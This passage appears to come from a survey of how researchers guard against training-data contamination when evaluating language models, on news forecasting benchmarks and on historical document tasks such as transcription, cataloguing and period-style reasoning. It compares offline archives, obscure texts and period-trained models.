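A drawback of FABench's speed is that most of the models tested came out after 1 July 2026, so the researchers had to rely on the models' stated cutoffs. They argue that none of the models seems to have memorised the outcomes, because without web access the best one scored 55 on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50. This result is reassuring, but it only tests recall.

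Renewing the test set also makes scores from different editions hard to compare. A model that scores 80% in March and a newer one that scores 83% in June have answered different questions. Running the same unchanged open model on every edition would help show whether the questions have become harder. But its background knowledge would go out of date, so the comparison would gradually become less fair to it.

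Putting the questions online makes a test set expire sooner, because the next crawl may collect them along with the answers. If the model has web access, publication can spoil the test even earlier. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes models that find pages about the benchmark while searching, and in the worst case a page containing both a question and its answer.

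### When the old news is the subject

Some research cannot use new articles. A historian measuring how newspapers wrote about strikes in the 1920s, for example, needs newspapers from that decade.

#### Documents that were never online

*Unlocking the Archives* (Humphries, Leddy et al., 2024) tested how well models transcribe handwriting from the 18th and 19th centuries. The first attempts used well-known online collections at McGill, Harvard and the University of Michigan. Google's Gemini refused nearly all of them, giving the reason as "recitation", which according to Google's documentation means the output might repeat training data. Error rates on these collections were several standard deviations lower than on uncontaminated pages.

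The researchers therefore built a test from 50 pages, dated 1761 to 1827, that they had photographed or copied during earlier projects and believed had never been online. Claude Sonnet 3.5 got 7.3% of the characters wrong. Gemini's warning still appeared for one page about once in 30 attempts, apparently because legal documents of that period share stock phrases. The team has kept the pages private so that they can be used to test later models.

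*Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR* (Levchenko, 2025) did the same on a larger scale, with 1,029 pages from 428 Russian books of the 18th century in a restricted library collection. The best of 12 models got 3.4% of the characters wrong. In 59% of the files, GPT-4o inserted letters that were already obsolete when the books were printed, so what a model has learned about old texts in general can distort its reading of a page it has never seen. Levchenko plans to release the transcriptions, which will end their use as a clean test for models trained afterwards. *Characterising AI Models for Cataloguing* (2026) used 87 newly scanned dissertations from the Bodleian Libraries in Oxford, mainly from the 16th and 17th centuries, and checked the models' answers against the library's card catalogue.

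None of these studies tested tone, summaries or forecasts, and none used newspapers. A model could not have memorised the text of an unpublished newspaper archive, but it could still know how the events turned out, because hundreds of online books might describe the same strikes. Offline archives are therefore best suited to testing tasks such as transcription, cataloguing and extracting names. They help with testing tone only if little about the events is recorded elsewhere.

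#### Obscure texts and models of the period

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models can write and reason like people of a given time and place. Its 866 questions come from 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930, including newspapers, diaries and trial records. The researchers avoided authors whom people often quote online. To check for memorisation, they removed 60 obscure or invented names from passages in 16 of the books and asked four models to restore them. None of the 240 answers was correct.

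The researchers published only a sample of the questions, but they think secrecy has limits because "the past is finite" and the texts are already public. They suggest instead that people who train historical models leave the listed books out of the training data.

They also compared ordinary models with some trained only on old text, such as Talkie 1930, which has 13 billion parameters. On fill-in-the-blank questions, the researchers checked which answer each model gave the highest probability. Talkie 1930 was right 39.5% of the time, against 18.2% for a web-trained Talkie model of the same size and 10.8% for Qwen 2.5, which is over five times as large. When models had to write their own answers, those trained on old text did clearly worse than commercial ones. Point-in-time models of recent news involve the same trade-off.

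Lee, Yang and colleagues also suggest using past events that a model recalls poorly, though mainly to train forecasters. Such events make a weak test set on their own, because recall tests don't detect everything a model has memorised.

| Option for old news | What it protects against | How far researchers have tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Documents never put online | Memory of the wording, but not of the events | Transcription and cataloguing, with 50 to 1,029 pages in the transcription tests |
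| Obscure published texts | Most memory of the wording | 187 texts from 1831 to 1930, with no sign of memorised names |
| Models trained only on text of the period | Later knowledge, if the dates are right | Small and medium-sized models, which write much less well than commercial ones |
| Events the model recalls poorly | Strong memories only | A proposal, mainly for training |

The historian studying old newspapers could combine these options. A commercial model and a period model could both rate the tone of the strike reports, while people label a random sample to correct both sets of ratings. If the two models disagree mainly about strikes that later became famous, the likely reason is the commercial model's hindsight.
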